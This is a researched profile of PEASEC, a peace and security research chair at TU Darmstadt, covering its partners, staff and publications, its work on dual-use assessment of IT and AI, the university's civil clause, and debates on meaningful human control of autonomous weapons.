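# PEASEC at TU Darmstadt: Peace and Security Research on Dual-Use AI

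## What is PEASEC, and how is it tied to German peace research?

PEASEC (Science and Technology for Peace and Security) is a chair, meaning a professorship and the researchers who work under it, in the computer science department of Technische Universität Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) in Hesse, Germany. Christian Reuter has held the chair since it began in 2017. The group combines computer science with peace and conflict research, on subjects ranging from cyberweapons to disaster warning apps. PEASEC says it has more than 40 team members and divides its work into three areas. The first, peace informatics and technical peace research, includes cyber war, arms control and dual use. The second covers information warfare and crisis informatics, the study of how people and emergency services use information technology in disasters and other crises. The third, usable safety, security and privacy, ranges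 from privacy tools for ordinary users to digital systems for farms and cities that keep working when something fails.

Peace research is the academic study of the causes of war and violence and of the conditions for peace. In Germany, political scientists do most of it. One of its old subjects is arms control, meaning agreements between states that limit the development, possession or use of weapons. Research on arms control needs technical expertise as well as political science, because a treaty on missiles or warheads is of little use unless each side can verify that the other is complying. Verification is largely technical work that requires knowing, for example, what a rocket launch looks like on a satellite image or how much weapons-grade material a reactor could have produced.

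Natural scientists also came to the field through dual use. Knowledge or technology is dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military ends, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Nuclear power was the model case. In *Computer science for peace*, a 2020 TU Darmstadt interview, Reuter says scientists were already asking in the 1950s and 1960s how to use nuclear power for energy supply but not for bombs.

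Reuter was interviewed because the German Council of Science and Humanities, which advises the federal and state governments on research policy, had called for the country to build up peace research in the natural sciences and engineering. He agreed that German peace research was much weaker in these fields than in political science. He said that only the Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker Centre at the University of Hamburg and TU Darmstadt did such research on a permanent basis. He held a chair in this field and so had an interest in the matter, but his reasons do not depend on it. Chemical weapons were in use in Syria, states had just ended missile treaties, and conflict in computer networks raised problems that older verification methods did little to solve.

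Satellites can detect a rocket launch but not a hack. Reuter said that nobody had fully traced the December 2017 attack on the German government, and investigators often cannot tell whether an intrusion is crime, espionage or a deliberate provocation between states. Cyberweapons are also hard to count. They usually consist of a flaw in software or hardware plus the code that exploits it, so a state that wants to keep such a weapon has to hide the flaw from the manufacturer. This also leaves other users of the product, such as electricity suppliers, exposed to attack.

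### How the chair began

Reuter came to these questions from emergency management. According to TU Darmstadt's notice of his appointment, *New at the Department* (2017), he studied information systems at the University of Siegen and in Dijon, and wrote a doctoral thesis on technology that helps organisations work together in a crisis. He had also worked as an IT consultant with companies including SAP, RWE and Deutsche Telekom, and had headed a division at Siegen's Institute for Information Systems. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Christian Reuter 0001*, lists papers from his Siegen years on topics such as communication during power cuts, self-help through social media in the German floods of 2013, and what emergency services across Europe thought of social media.

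He earned a second doctorate in 2022 at Radboud University in Nijmegen. The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists its field as security policy. The thesis, on how citizens and authorities see social media in public safety, belongs to the same line of research as the Siegen papers. Crisis research has remained one of the chair's largest subjects.

The university made the post a full professorship in computer science. The 2017 notice announced close cooperation with the Department of History and Social Sciences on its degree programme in international studies and peace and conflict studies, and Reuter now holds a second membership in that department. As a result, Reuter's doctoral researchers can qualify as computer scientists or, as a few have, as social scientists, and the group has to satisfy reviewers from both fields.

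TU Darmstadt also had a tradition of peace research before the chair was founded, through IANUS, an interdisciplinary working group on science, technology and peace. In 2017, Reuter named IANUS as one of the things that drew him to the university. By 2020 it was a network within TU Darmstadt's Forum for Interdisciplinary Research. A student prize is also named after IANUS. Stefka Schmid, who later earned a doctorate at the chair, won it for a master's thesis on how AI spreads between civilian and military uses across the European Union, according to PEASEC.

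### Reuter's programme

In the 2020 article "Towards IT Peace Research", Reuter named the field he had in mind. The article discusses the challenges of working between computer science and peace and conflict research. It appeared in the journal *Sicherheit und Frieden* (Security and Peace), in an issue on natural science and technical peace research. Reuter edited the issue with Jürgen Altmann, Malte Göttsche and Mirko Himmel, according to the university bibliography TUbiblio. The interview from the same year describes how the group approaches this interdisciplinary work.

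Reuter told TU Darmstadt that PEASEC's work starts with a problem in society, and the technical question comes later. Researchers first use empirical social science methods to study how people use social media in a conflict and which narratives manipulators push. Then they build a tool in response. Reuter's examples were TrustyTweet, a browser plug-in that points out signs of fake news on Twitter, and software for analysing social media data, which the group was designing from the outset so that nobody could misuse it to track individuals. Finally, PEASEC tests the tool where people would use it, such as in a disaster control agency.

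Reuter's description of peace research is very broad. It could cover almost any tool that reduces harm in a conflict or crisis, including TrustyTweet, which is very different from a missile treaty. This breadth lets computer scientists contribute what they are good at without waiting for governments to negotiate. It also means that the chair's peace research includes a good deal of work that other departments would classify as cybersecurity or human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.

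Reuter's best-known public position follows from the same emphasis on design. He said in the interview that computer scientists should accept that "our work can also cause damage" and that values other than money belong in the design of software. He also said they should decide during development which uses to permit, for example by excluding certain uses of a program or releasing certain modules only in encrypted form.

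Reuter conceded in the same conversation that dual use is especially hard in information technology, because people can change software fairly easily and use it for purposes its makers never intended. A restriction in the code makes misuse harder, but it does not stop a state that has the source code and the staff to rewrite it. So the early decision matters most when the potential misuser is an ordinary customer, and least in the military cases that make the argument urgent. The argument also appeals to the profession's conscience, but individual developers rarely decide alone what their employer sells. Universities can adopt a civil clause, a commitment to research and teach only for civilian or peaceful purposes, and the group has since surveyed these clauses across Germany. Between 2019 and 2021, Reuter and Thea Riebe worked with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann on a more methodical approach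 to such decisions, in a project that TU Darmstadt's *IT Research of Concern* describes.

### The arms control partners

PEASEC's most important partner in peace research is the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). PRIF was founded in 1970 and joined the Leibniz Association, a group of publicly funded German research institutes, in 2009. The federal government and the state of Hesse fund PRIF. It runs the Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR) with TU Darmstadt and the University of Giessen. The German Foreign Office funds the cluster from 2023 to 2027, according to a press release on the science news service idw (2025).

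CNTR does much of what the Council of Science and Humanities asked for. CNTR Monitor's *Editorial* (2024) explains that political scientists there work with biologists, chemists, physicists, mechanical engineers and computer scientists because neither side can judge the effect of a new technology on war without the other. The cluster assesses the risks of particular technologies and looks for technical work that could help, for example by making treaty compliance easier to monitor. Its yearly report, the *CNTR Monitor*, took dual use as its theme in 2024 and AI in 2025. According to PEASEC, Reuter co-heads the cluster's research group on emerging disruptive technologies. Reuter and Schmid wrote the 2025 report's chapter on the AI race.

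Göttsche, who co-edits the *Monitor*, leads Science for Nuclear Diplomacy, a group shared by TU Darmstadt and PRIF. It develops ways to verify nuclear agreements and estimates what a country's nuclear programme could contribute to a weapon. PEASEC covers the digital side, where there is far less to measure and there are far fewer treaty obligations to verify.

The cluster has made the field around Darmstadt considerably larger than the one Reuter described in 2020, but not yet permanent. The Foreign Office's commitment ends in 2027, while the council called for lasting structures.

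TraCe, a Hessian research centre, studies how political violence is changing. According to PEASEC, it entered its second phase in 2026. It connects the chair with researchers who study violence in general, including violence that does not involve computers.

### The security partners

The rest of the network concerns security and resilience. The largest partner is ATHENE, a cybersecurity research centre of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's large applied research organisation. ATHENE's members are two Fraunhofer institutes, TU Darmstadt, Goethe University Frankfurt and the Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences. The federal research ministry and Hesse's science ministry fund ATHENE, according to PEASEC's *SecUrban*. SecUrban, on secure urban infrastructure, was one of several ATHENE projects at the chair. Others deal with privacy, public awareness of cyber threats and, since 2026, how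 human analysts and AI can share cybersecurity work.

CYSEC, TU Darmstadt's umbrella for cybersecurity and privacy, includes 19 research groups from five departments, among them physics and biology. Reuter was deputy speaker from 2021 and became speaker after an election in April 2026, according to TU Darmstadt's *Profile Topic Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026). A peace researcher now represents the university's security research as a whole, which suggests that colleagues in computer science respect his chair.

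CROSSING was a large cryptography programme at the university, funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), the main public funder of university research in Germany. PEASEC announced the programme's conclusion in 2026. Cryptographers in CROSSING worked on methods that would withstand attacks by quantum computers. PEASEC had a smaller role, and describes a subproject on when, and for whom, visible and understandable indicators lead to better decisions about privacy and security. The DFG's *Project Details* also lists Reuter as a former participant in a doctoral programme on privacy and trust for mobile users.

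emergenCITY brings the chair back to Reuter's original subject. The centre studies digital cities that can withstand crises, and PEASEC members have worked there on warnings delivered through smart homes and on mobile networks that go on working locally after an area loses its internet connection.

The Foreign Office funds arms control work through CNTR, while research ministries, the state of Hesse and the DFG have funded most of the security work. Of the thirteen projects on PEASEC's site in 2026, only CNTR and TraCe clearly belong to peace and conflict research, while at least five concern cybersecurity, privacy or online hate. German arms control funding alone could hardly support a group of this size, and the mix of subjects reflects that limit as well as Reuter's own interests.

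### Textbooks, conferences and teaching

*Information Technology for Peace and Security*, edited by Reuter and first published in 2019, is the closest thing the field has to a common curriculum. According to TUbiblio, twenty people co-wrote its closing chapter on the future of the field, including Altmann, Nordmann and the PRIF researcher Niklas Schörnig, so the book represents a wider group than the chair. The second edition, published in 2024, covers cyber conflict, cyber peace, arms control, attribution (establishing who was behind an attack), infrastructure and AI.

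The German textbook *Sicherheitskritische Mensch-Computer-Interaktion* (Safety-Critical Human-Computer Interaction) is a year older and closer to Reuter's earlier career. It covers the design of systems whose failure or misuse can injure people or do serious damage, such as control room software. Reuter was the founding speaker of the German Informatics Society's section on this topic, and the section's thirteenth annual workshop was in 2026.

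The Science Peace Security conferences bring together people who apply natural science and engineering to questions of war and peace. PEASEC counted the 2023 conference among the main events of its year. The chair also reaches people outside the discipline. In 2025, eighty years after the bombing of Hiroshima, almost 200 people came to a discussion about the Manhattan Project and the responsibility of scientists.

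The chair's course that reaches the most students, Computer Science and Society, has little to do with weapons. PEASEC (2024) introduced the course, which has been compulsory for all computer science bachelor's students at Darmstadt since 2024. In 2024, the group also supervised around 30 bachelor's and master's theses. It bases a lecture on the English textbook, and students often co-author its papers. The group has also won the university's Athene Award for teaching, in a special category for interdisciplinary courses.

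### Who works there, and who has left

Marc-André Kaufhold was the first to finish a doctorate at the chair, in 2020, with a thesis on filtering information in crises. In 2026 Kaufhold completed a habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, on tools that help people keep track of cyber threats. Riebe's 2022 thesis was on assessing dual-use technology. Katrin Hartwig works on misinformation, Markus Bayer on language models for cybersecurity, and Philipp Kühn on threat intelligence, the collection and analysis of information about attackers. Kaufhold and Hartwig have each stood in for a professor, Kaufhold in the winter of 2024–25 and Hartwig a year later.

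PEASEC celebrated its tenth doctorate in 2025. Nine of the ten degrees were in science or engineering, and Schmid's was in the humanities and social sciences, for a thesis on technology and international relations. One of the ten theses, by Thomas Reinhold in 2023, was on cyber arms control. Most of the others were on farming, privacy, misinformation or emergencies.

Staff changes since then have affected the peace research side in particular. Reinhold was on PEASEC's staff list in mid-2025 but not in late November. Schmid and Tom Biselli, who works on privacy and misinformation, had left by spring 2026. Laura Guntrum, who studies violence against activists through digital technology, was still there that spring, having recently completed her doctorate, but had left by summer. Some of those who left have continued to work on the subject. Reinhold and Schmid both co-wrote the November 2025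 *CNTR Monitor*, and in 2026 Guntrum won first place in a prize awarded by FIfF, a German association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility.

Riebe and Anja-Liisa Krichbaum (formerly Gonsior) remain. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a European network of research institutes, lists Krichbaum's speciality as arms control and norms for emerging technologies. The newcomers include Ira Helsloot, a professor who had already written with Reuter about decisions in cyber incidents. Judging by these lists, only a few people at the chair have expertise on weapons and treaties, and the chair has lost some of that expertise since 2025, while the cybersecurity and crisis teams have kept most of their senior members.

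### The publication record

PEASEC counts more than 500 publications, most of them peer-reviewed. By early 2026, dblp listed 73 journal articles and 146 conference papers by Reuter, including those from his years at Siegen. The work usually appears at CHI and CSCW, the main conferences on human-computer interaction, in the journal *Behaviour & Information Technology*, in the proceedings on privacy-enhancing technologies, and at German meetings such as Mensch und Computer. In 2024, the group published over 60 papers, 15 of them in venues it rates as top-tier.

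Judging by these venues, the group's audience is mostly other computer scientists. None of Reuter's 2025 entries in dblp has weapons or arms control in its title. But the imbalance is smaller than dblp suggests, because the database covers computer science and leaves out much of what peace researchers read, including "Towards IT Peace Research". PEASEC sorts its own publication list by several rankings and warns that not all rankings suit interdisciplinary research.

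PEASEC has published many papers, and its prizes, including best paper awards at CHI and CSCW in 2024, are evidence that specialists in human-computer interaction think well of the work. The Foreign Office funds a cluster that Reuter helps to lead, a European disarmament network lists his researchers, and in 2026 the chair took part in an evening for parliamentarians on the changing character of war. These links show that the group has access to policymakers, but showing that it influenced a treaty position, a procurement rule or a product would take evidence from the people who made those decisions.

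## How does the group assess dual use in AI and other computing research?

Developers can follow Reuter's advice to decide early which uses a program should permit only if they can recognise a risky project. Biologists had already worked on this problem, and they use the term "dual-use research of concern" for work meant to do good that others could easily misapply to do harm. Riebe, Reuter and Nordmann tried to apply this idea to software in their project "IT Research of Concern". According to TU Darmstadt, they worked on cases from AI, social media analysis, cybersecurity and open-source intelligence (information gathered from publicly available sources). Riebe's doctoral thesis, *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs* (2023), groups the resulting studies under three tasks: monitoring how technology moves between civilian and military users, governing it, and designing it.

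### Three definitions of dual use

In *Creative Uses of IT*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter compare three definitions of dual use. The civilian–military definition, familiar from nuclear power, depends on who uses the technology. Life scientists define dual use by outcome, asking whether beneficial research could also do harm. Their equipment is cheaper and easier to get than a reactor, so they worry about terrorists and accidents as well as armies. In 2010, the philosopher John Forge proposed a narrower definition, under which an item is dual-use if its makers had a main purpose other than weapons, but there is a high enough risk that someone could use it to design or produce a weapon, or as part of an improvised one.

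These definitions can classify the same program differently. Suppose a company builds a voice-cloning program for patients who are losing their speech, criminals use it to impersonate people's relatives on the phone, and no army is interested in it. The program is dual-use under a definition based on harm. It is not dual-use under the civilian–military definition, because all its users are civilians, or under Forge's definition, because a cloned voice is not a weapon. If an army then uses the program to fake an enemy commander's orders, the program also becomes dual-use under the civilian–military definition, but still not under Forge's.

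Riebe and colleagues note that Forge's test leaves out harmful technology that is not a weapon. They treat a technology as dual-use if it meets any of the definitions. This covers both the voice program and an army's accounting software, so people can infer little from the label about how dangerous a technology is, and they still have to assess that.

The cyber policy scholar Herbert Lin has objected that IT does not belong in this category as physics, biology and chemistry do. Information and communication serve almost any purpose and do not injure anyone in themselves. The definition of weapons of mass destruction in US law similarly covers poisons, pathogens and radiation but not code, even though sabotage of critical infrastructure could kill many people. Riebe and colleagues reply that software can be a component of a weapon or the weapon itself, so an assessor has to look at what a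 particular program would contribute. They concede much of Lin's point by giving up on judging IT as a whole, but their answer is sufficient for specific programs, since it lets an assessor send a program that selects targets to a weapons expert without doing the same for a spreadsheet.

Dual-use questions come up occasionally in practice. In a 2015 study that Riebe and colleagues cite, 11% of senior editors at engineering and technology journals had encountered them in submitted papers. Riebe and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Jasmin Haunschild and others as evidence that students know about the ethical and dual-use risks of AI, though knowing about a risk does not necessarily lead someone to turn down a project. Haunschild, Jung and Reuter studied computer science students' attitudes to a volunteer force for cybersecurity in *Dual-use in volunteer operations?* (2023).

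### Why controls range from training to export law

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is a problem in controlling any new technology. Early on, developers can change the technology easily but cannot foresee what it will do. By the time the harm is visible, companies and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

It explains why no single kind of control is enough. A ban on basic research would stop much harmless work, so at that stage universities mostly train researchers to notice risks. Ethical guidelines apply at the next stage, and export law applies last, once there is a product that officials can describe and put on a list. The two computing technologies that governments have tried hardest to control through export law show how difficult control is at this late stage.

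The first case was encryption, which was mainly a military technology after the Second World War. The United States restricted trade in it. Civilian demand grew with the World Wide Web, and from 1992 the US government repeatedly loosened the rules and exempted mass-market products. Officials then argued for limits based on key length, or for key escrow, in which someone keeps a copy of the key so that the police can decrypt messages. Developers and civil rights activists fought key escrow and deliberately undermined the export rules, in what became known as the crypto wars. Today the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among exporting states, covers encryption, while EU rules exempt software in the public domain.

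In 2013, the Wassenaar member states added intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences and extracts data, to their control list. The controls apply to the tools for building, delivering and operating such software. Security companies complained that the vague wording could also cover the tools they use to find and repair flaws, and the member states made exceptions for debuggers and some other products. The controls have not always prevented unapproved exports. Riebe and colleagues cite the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte on the spyware FinFisher, which the Turkish government used in 2016 and 2017 although Germany had not approved its export.

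Riebe and colleagues write that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not yet cover AI. The arrangement does not control AI as a category, but it does cover some products that contain AI, because its munitions list includes software specially designed for the weapons on it. Otherwise, governments have concentrated on hardware. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, and the EU added advanced computing chips to its own dual-use list in 2025.

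Riebe and colleagues also present the EU's AI Act as a model for other governments, but it offers very little for military AI. The version the EU adopted in 2024 exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does cover systems sold for both civilian and military use.

### Assessing a technology while it is still changeable

The group sees the most promise in the early stage. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, and its practitioners aim to advise policymakers, inform public debate and influence the technology itself. Some work for parliaments, as the German Bundestag's technology assessment office does, and others involve affected groups or work alongside developers during a project. They rely on the precautionary principle. In the philosopher Hans Jonas's strict version, if a hopeful and a pessimistic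 scenario are both possible, the pessimistic one should guide the decision. This is too strict to apply literally to a general-purpose technology like AI, because somebody can think of a bad scenario for nearly every program. An assessor also has to judge how likely the scenario is and how much the project adds to what an attacker could already do.

Value sensitive design brings the assessment into the developers' daily work. They find out empirically, often through interviews or user studies, which values matter to the people a system will affect. Then they look for conflicts, such as between an analyst's wish for complete data and a citizen's privacy, and for a design that eases them. In "IT Research of Concern", the group adapted this method to look for signs of dual use.

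Reuter's appeal to developers is limited here too. Riebe and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jan Gogoll and others, who found that most ethical questions about software are settled by law or by a company's choice of business before a developer sees them. Developers still make some important decisions, such as which AI model or database to use. Even these are hard to check because modern software projects change often, and an assessment made in the first month may not fit the product in the sixth month.

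### Does AI cross between civilian and military research?

Many scholars assume that AI moves easily from civilian companies to the military, because companies develop most of it and software is easy to copy. In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) tested this assumption with patents. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so a weapons patent that cites an AI patent is a sign that knowledge has moved from civilian to military use.

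The researchers collected 5,365 patents from EU member states, dated from January 2008 to 1 June 2018. Some were from the patent class for special computing models such as neural networks, which represented civilian AI, and the others were from the classes for weapons and ammunition. Only 724 of the patents cited other patents. They made 2,438 citations, of which 524 came from AI patents, 1,890 from weapons patents and 24 from unknown origins. No citation connected the AI class with the weapons classes.

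An arms manufacturer can also patent things that are not weapons, so the team sorted German patents by company as well. A company counted as defence if it was among the world's hundred largest arms sellers or made most of its sales from arms. The results cover 804 links between companies, 109 of them for AI patents:

| Direction in which knowledge moved | AI patents | Weapons patents |
|---|---:|---:|
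| Civilian to civilian company | 93 | 72 |
| Civilian to defence company | 12 | 0 |
| Defence to civilian company | 3 | 101 |
| Defence to defence company | 1 | 522 |

Schmid and colleagues describe this as almost no diffusion between civilian and military companies. But the twelve links from civilian to defence companies make up 11% of the AI links and go in the direction usually assumed. The discussion of the results does not mention these twelve links. They may not be military, since the study counts Airbus as a defence company and Airbus also builds airliners.

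The absence of citations between AI and weapons patents is weak evidence that AI stays in civilian hands. Engineers can learn about machine learning from papers, public code and new colleagues without leaving a trace in a patent. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that their method could also miss secret patents, trade secrets and machine learning bought as a service. The weapons classes are narrow and can leave out military AI that isn't a weapon, such as software that analyses surveillance images or plans supplies. The data also end in mid-2018, before large language models gave armed forces a new kind of AI to buy. Schmid and colleagues are right to say that they found no evidence of AI spreading from civilian to military patents, but they go too far when they later say that the results contradict the idea of easy diffusion.

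In the second half of the study, the team examined the values behind the research by reading 13 public documents from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German institute that does both civilian and military work on imaging and related systems. They classified seven documents as military, on subjects such as camouflage, drone swarms and 3D models of urban terrain, and six as civilian, including work on surgery and self-driving cars. The military documents stressed accuracy, robustness and information quality more, while the civilian ones put more stress on explainability.

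This is plausible, because a wrong target can kill people and a surgeon needs to know why a system gives a warning. But 13 documents from one institute can only suggest a pattern, as Schmid and colleagues say. Some of their coding is also doubtful. They treat the word "expressiveness" in a paper on planning a car's path as a sign of explainability, but in that field it usually means the range of movements a method can represent.

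"Measuring Spillover Effects from Defense to Civilian Sectors", an earlier study by the same three researchers, tracked people instead of patents. It examined the LinkedIn profiles of 513 research and development staff who had worked for one of Germany's three largest arms companies at some point between 2009 and 2019. Of the 513, 257 had worked only for defence companies, 154 others had held at least half of their jobs in defence, and 102 had held most of theirs in the civilian sector. Those who had worked only for defence companies had held an average of 3.2 jobs, compared with 4.6 for the mostly civilian group.

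The researchers concluded that little knowledge spills over from defence to civilian companies. Their data could also be read differently, since 256 of the 513 people had worked in both sectors. That is a lot of movement compared with what the patents show, and engineers who change jobs take along skills that patents don't describe. However, the study did not single out AI, the share of jobs in each sector does not show which sector someone worked in first, and nobody knows how many of the companies' employees use LinkedIn. The researchers were also uneasy about using personal profiles outside the context in which people had agreed to share them, and recommended using less personal data in future work.

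### TU Darmstadt's civil clause

Dual-use assessment usually depends on researchers volunteering for it, but TU Darmstadt has built it into project planning. The university committed to non-military sources of research funding in 1973. Its senate adopted the present civil clause in 2012, after a debate that had involved staff and students since 2011 (TU Darmstadt, 2012). Under the clause, research, teaching and studies "exclusively pursue peaceful goals and serve civilian purposes", as quoted in TU Darmstadt's *Mission*.

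Most German universities with a civil clause only made a declaration, but TU Darmstadt added a procedure in 2014 in which researchers answer eight questions about a project. The university's *Completing the Zivilklausel checklist* explains the questions with examples, several of which are close to current AI research.

Suppose an arms company offers to pay a computer vision group for software that finds people in drone video. The researchers want to use it to locate earthquake survivors. The company also sells reconnaissance drones to armies, and wants to check the group's papers for military secrets before publication.

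| Question | Answer for the drone project |
|---|---|
| 1. Is it purely basic research? | No, it has a definite application. |
| 2. Does it have peaceful aims? | Rescue is peaceful, but pattern recognition is a typical dual-use field, so the researchers have to consider likely applications. |
| 3. Does it serve only civilian purposes? | No, if the company can put the software in its military drones. |
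| 4. If military use is possible, does it go beyond protection, supply, intelligence and immediate defence? | Detecting a threat does not. Selecting people to attack does. |
| 5. Does the design steer the results towards peaceful uses? | Only if the researchers build in limits, for example by optimising the software for disaster scenes. |
| 6. Is the funder a military body or an arms company? | Yes. This does not rule the project out, but makes question 7 essential. |
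| 7. Could the researchers become dependent on the funder? | Possibly, if it pays for much of the group or controls what happens to the results. |
| 8. Could military secrecy delay or prevent publication? | Yes. The university sees this as a clear sign that a project has moved beyond dual use into military research. |

The hardest case for this project lies between questions 2 and 4. In its notes, TU Darmstadt gives algorithms that help combat drones tell combatants from civilians as an example of problematic research. But it also counts preventing civilian losses as a form of protection, which the clause permits. The drone company could describe the same software either way, so the researchers would have to consider the system around it and who gives the orders.

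The difficulty that Reuter conceded about changing software also applies to Question 5. The notes suggest building rescue robots that nobody can armour, but a company with a copy of an image recognition model can retrain it on pictures of soldiers. Keeping control of the model would protect the civilian purpose better than choosing peaceful training data, but an arms company is unlikely to pay for software without receiving a copy.

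Based on these answers, the researchers could drop the project, add a written justification to the file or go to the university's ethics commission. The commission's vote is a recommendation to the university administration. Its work is confidential and its annual report to the senate is aggregated, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often the clause has stopped or changed a project. In Universität Hamburg's *Civil Clause*, a science faculty also refers its researchers to these questions.

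### The dispute since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made civil clauses a national issue in Germany. Critics say the clauses make it harder to equip the armed forces when the country needs better defences. They also say that a university restricts its researchers' freedom if it bars them from accepting money for lawful work, and that nobody can clearly separate civilian from military technology.

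acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, makes an economic argument against separation. It says the country wastes possible synergies in fields such as AI, space and cybersecurity because civilian and military innovation run on separate tracks. The patent study gives this some support, since a lack of exchange is just what Schmid and colleagues reported. acatech adds that separation raises the risk of civilian findings reaching security-critical settings in an uncoordinated way. Peace researchers share that worry, though they would draw other conclusions from it.

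Governments have adopted the critics' position. In a statement to the Bundestag, an expert from BOKU University in Vienna said that a European Commission paper from January 2024 favoured funding dual-use research. The expert interpreted a German research ministry paper from that March as a plan to undermine civil clauses. Bavaria banned the clauses by law. Its constitutional court upheld the ban in March 2026 but did not allow the state to force universities to cooperate with the armed forces, according to Stemmler's (2026) article *Zum Abschuss freigegeben* in the left-wing daily *junge Welt*.

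PEASEC's researchers are on the other side of this dispute. Riebe and Altmann wrote a statement for FONAS, an association of scientists who work on disarmament, against undermining the separation of civilian and military research. The statement appears in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025). In their chapter, Riebe and colleagues are more conciliatory and accept that the German military is democratically legitimate and needs equipment. They respond that civil clauses mainly make researchers discuss their aims, while limiting the influence of arms companies and secrecy agreements, and still allow some military-related research.

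That is a good answer for Darmstadt, where the procedure leaves room for protective equipment and borderline cases, but it is less convincing for universities that rule out military research altogether. Each exception also makes it harder to claim that a clause keeps a university civilian. The strongest reasons for Darmstadt's version are those behind questions 7 and 8, which concern dependence on a funder and bans on publishing. Both damage a university whatever one thinks of the army, and researchers can check a contract for them without predicting how somebody will use an algorithm in ten years.

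Some German universities still support civil clauses. Riebe and colleagues cite a count of 76 that had one in 2024, and THGA, a technical university in Bochum, adopted its own in May 2026 (*Zivilklausel der Technischen Hochschule Georg Agricola*, 2026).

The chair has helped continue the discussion at Darmstadt. Reuter spoke at the October 2025 event on Hiroshima, which partly concerned the civil clause, and PEASEC announced a FONAS expert meeting on dual-use funding and civil clauses for that December. In February 2026 the chair helped organise an evening on security-related research. The invitation, TU Darmstadt's *FiF DenkRäume 1.26*, raised the question of what role the clause should play after the upheavals in security policy, but did not propose an answer. The events do not appear to have led to any published resolution.

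The clause has not changed either. In August 2026, the state of Hesse and the university signed an agreement on goals up to 2031. HMWK's *Zielvereinbarung 2026 bis 2031* (2026) covers AI and nuclear fusion but does not mention the clause or defence research. The ethics commission still checks projects against the clause, and TU Darmstadt has scheduled six commission meetings for 2027.

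## What has it concluded about autonomous weapons, the AI race and cyber arms control?

Darmstadt's civil clause binds only one university, so limits on what armies use have to come from states. Since 2014, states have met at United Nations talks in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose their own targets.

### Meaningful human control

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols already regulate landmines and blinding lasers. *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?* (Diehl and Lambach, 2022) adopts the Pentagon's definition of these weapons, which covers those that can select and engage targets after activation without further action by a human operator. Campaigners and some governments want the convention to require meaningful human control, where a person keeps real understanding of, and influence over, a weapon's use of force.

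Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examined what participants in the 2018 talks meant by control. Of the 43 documents they analysed, 31 came from the talks, including working papers, government statements and submissions by campaigners. Four more concerned US military positions, and eight were news articles, interviews or company press releases. The researchers tagged passages by subject, and used 1,176 tags for the relationship between people and machines:

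| View of the relationship | Share of tags |
|---|---:|
| The machine has human-like qualities | 19.1% |
| Technology is a driving force | 8.3% |
| People and machines interact, with neither on top | 23.3% |
| People rank above machines | 24.8% |
| People control machines | 21.3% |
| People have "meaningful human control" | 3.2% |

In almost half of the tags, people ranked above machines in some way, but only about 38 tags explicitly concerned meaningful human control. Those came mainly from campaigners, the Red Cross and states that wanted a ban.

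Riebe and colleagues treat the counts as indications only. The percentages do not measure government opinion, since the sample includes a Samsung recruitment announcement and an interview with the head of the robot maker iRobot. The researchers also gave US positions extra weight and did not measure whether a second person would tag the passages the same way.

Governments disagreed about meaningful human control. Brazil called it the most promising approach and said it required a person who could step in and override the machine "when operationally possible". Estonia and Finland replied that a person need not exercise control at the moment of the attack. France wanted commanders to be able to judge how reliable and predictable a system was. The United States objected that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still approve its recommendations by reflex. Estonia also denied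 that meaningful human control was an emerging norm of international law.

The dispute over timing matters most in practice. A drone may lock on to a target that its pilot has approved, lose radio contact because of jamming, and attack anyway. Estonia and Finland could say that the pilot had exercised control beforehand. A strict reading of Brazil's condition would prohibit the drone, though the phrase "when operationally possible" might allow an exception.

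Riebe and colleagues used value sensitive design to turn this argument into requirements that engineers can build and test. They identified 23 values in the documents. Time had the most tags with 77, followed by predictability with 74 and reliability with 70, while a person's ability to intervene had just over 20. The count for time is too high because it includes stock phrases such as "in the meantime". Still, the researchers had good reason to stress time, since an operator without time to think can make little use of an override.

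Riebe and colleagues advise that a weapon should not fire automatically once it has identified a target. The operator should have to approve or reject each attack on a screen that lists the steps by which the system found the target. Developers should record and evaluate each step when they train the software, and armies should train the operators properly. They also warn against designing for precision and efficiency alone, since a precise weapon can still hit the wrong building.

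Requiring operators to press "yes" or "no" does not resolve the American objection, because they can press "yes" by reflex too. The study covers only the first, conceptual stage of value sensitive design. It would take user studies to find out whether a particular screen makes soldiers think.

Recent wars have made the time problem more pressing. In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) writes that the Pentagon's Maven system helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. Späth concludes that the tempo of modern operations makes meaningful human review "mathematically implausible at scale". How much time reviewers have depends on staffing. One team reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would have less than 90 seconds for each, but twenty teams would have almost half an hour. But these systems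 also save staff. In a test Späth cites, 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. A useful rule on human control would therefore have to cover the number of reviewers and their time per target, as well as requiring a person to approve each strike.

States are not close to adopting such a rule. A review conference of the convention ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The states did not commit to the binding rules that the UN Secretary-General had wanted. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

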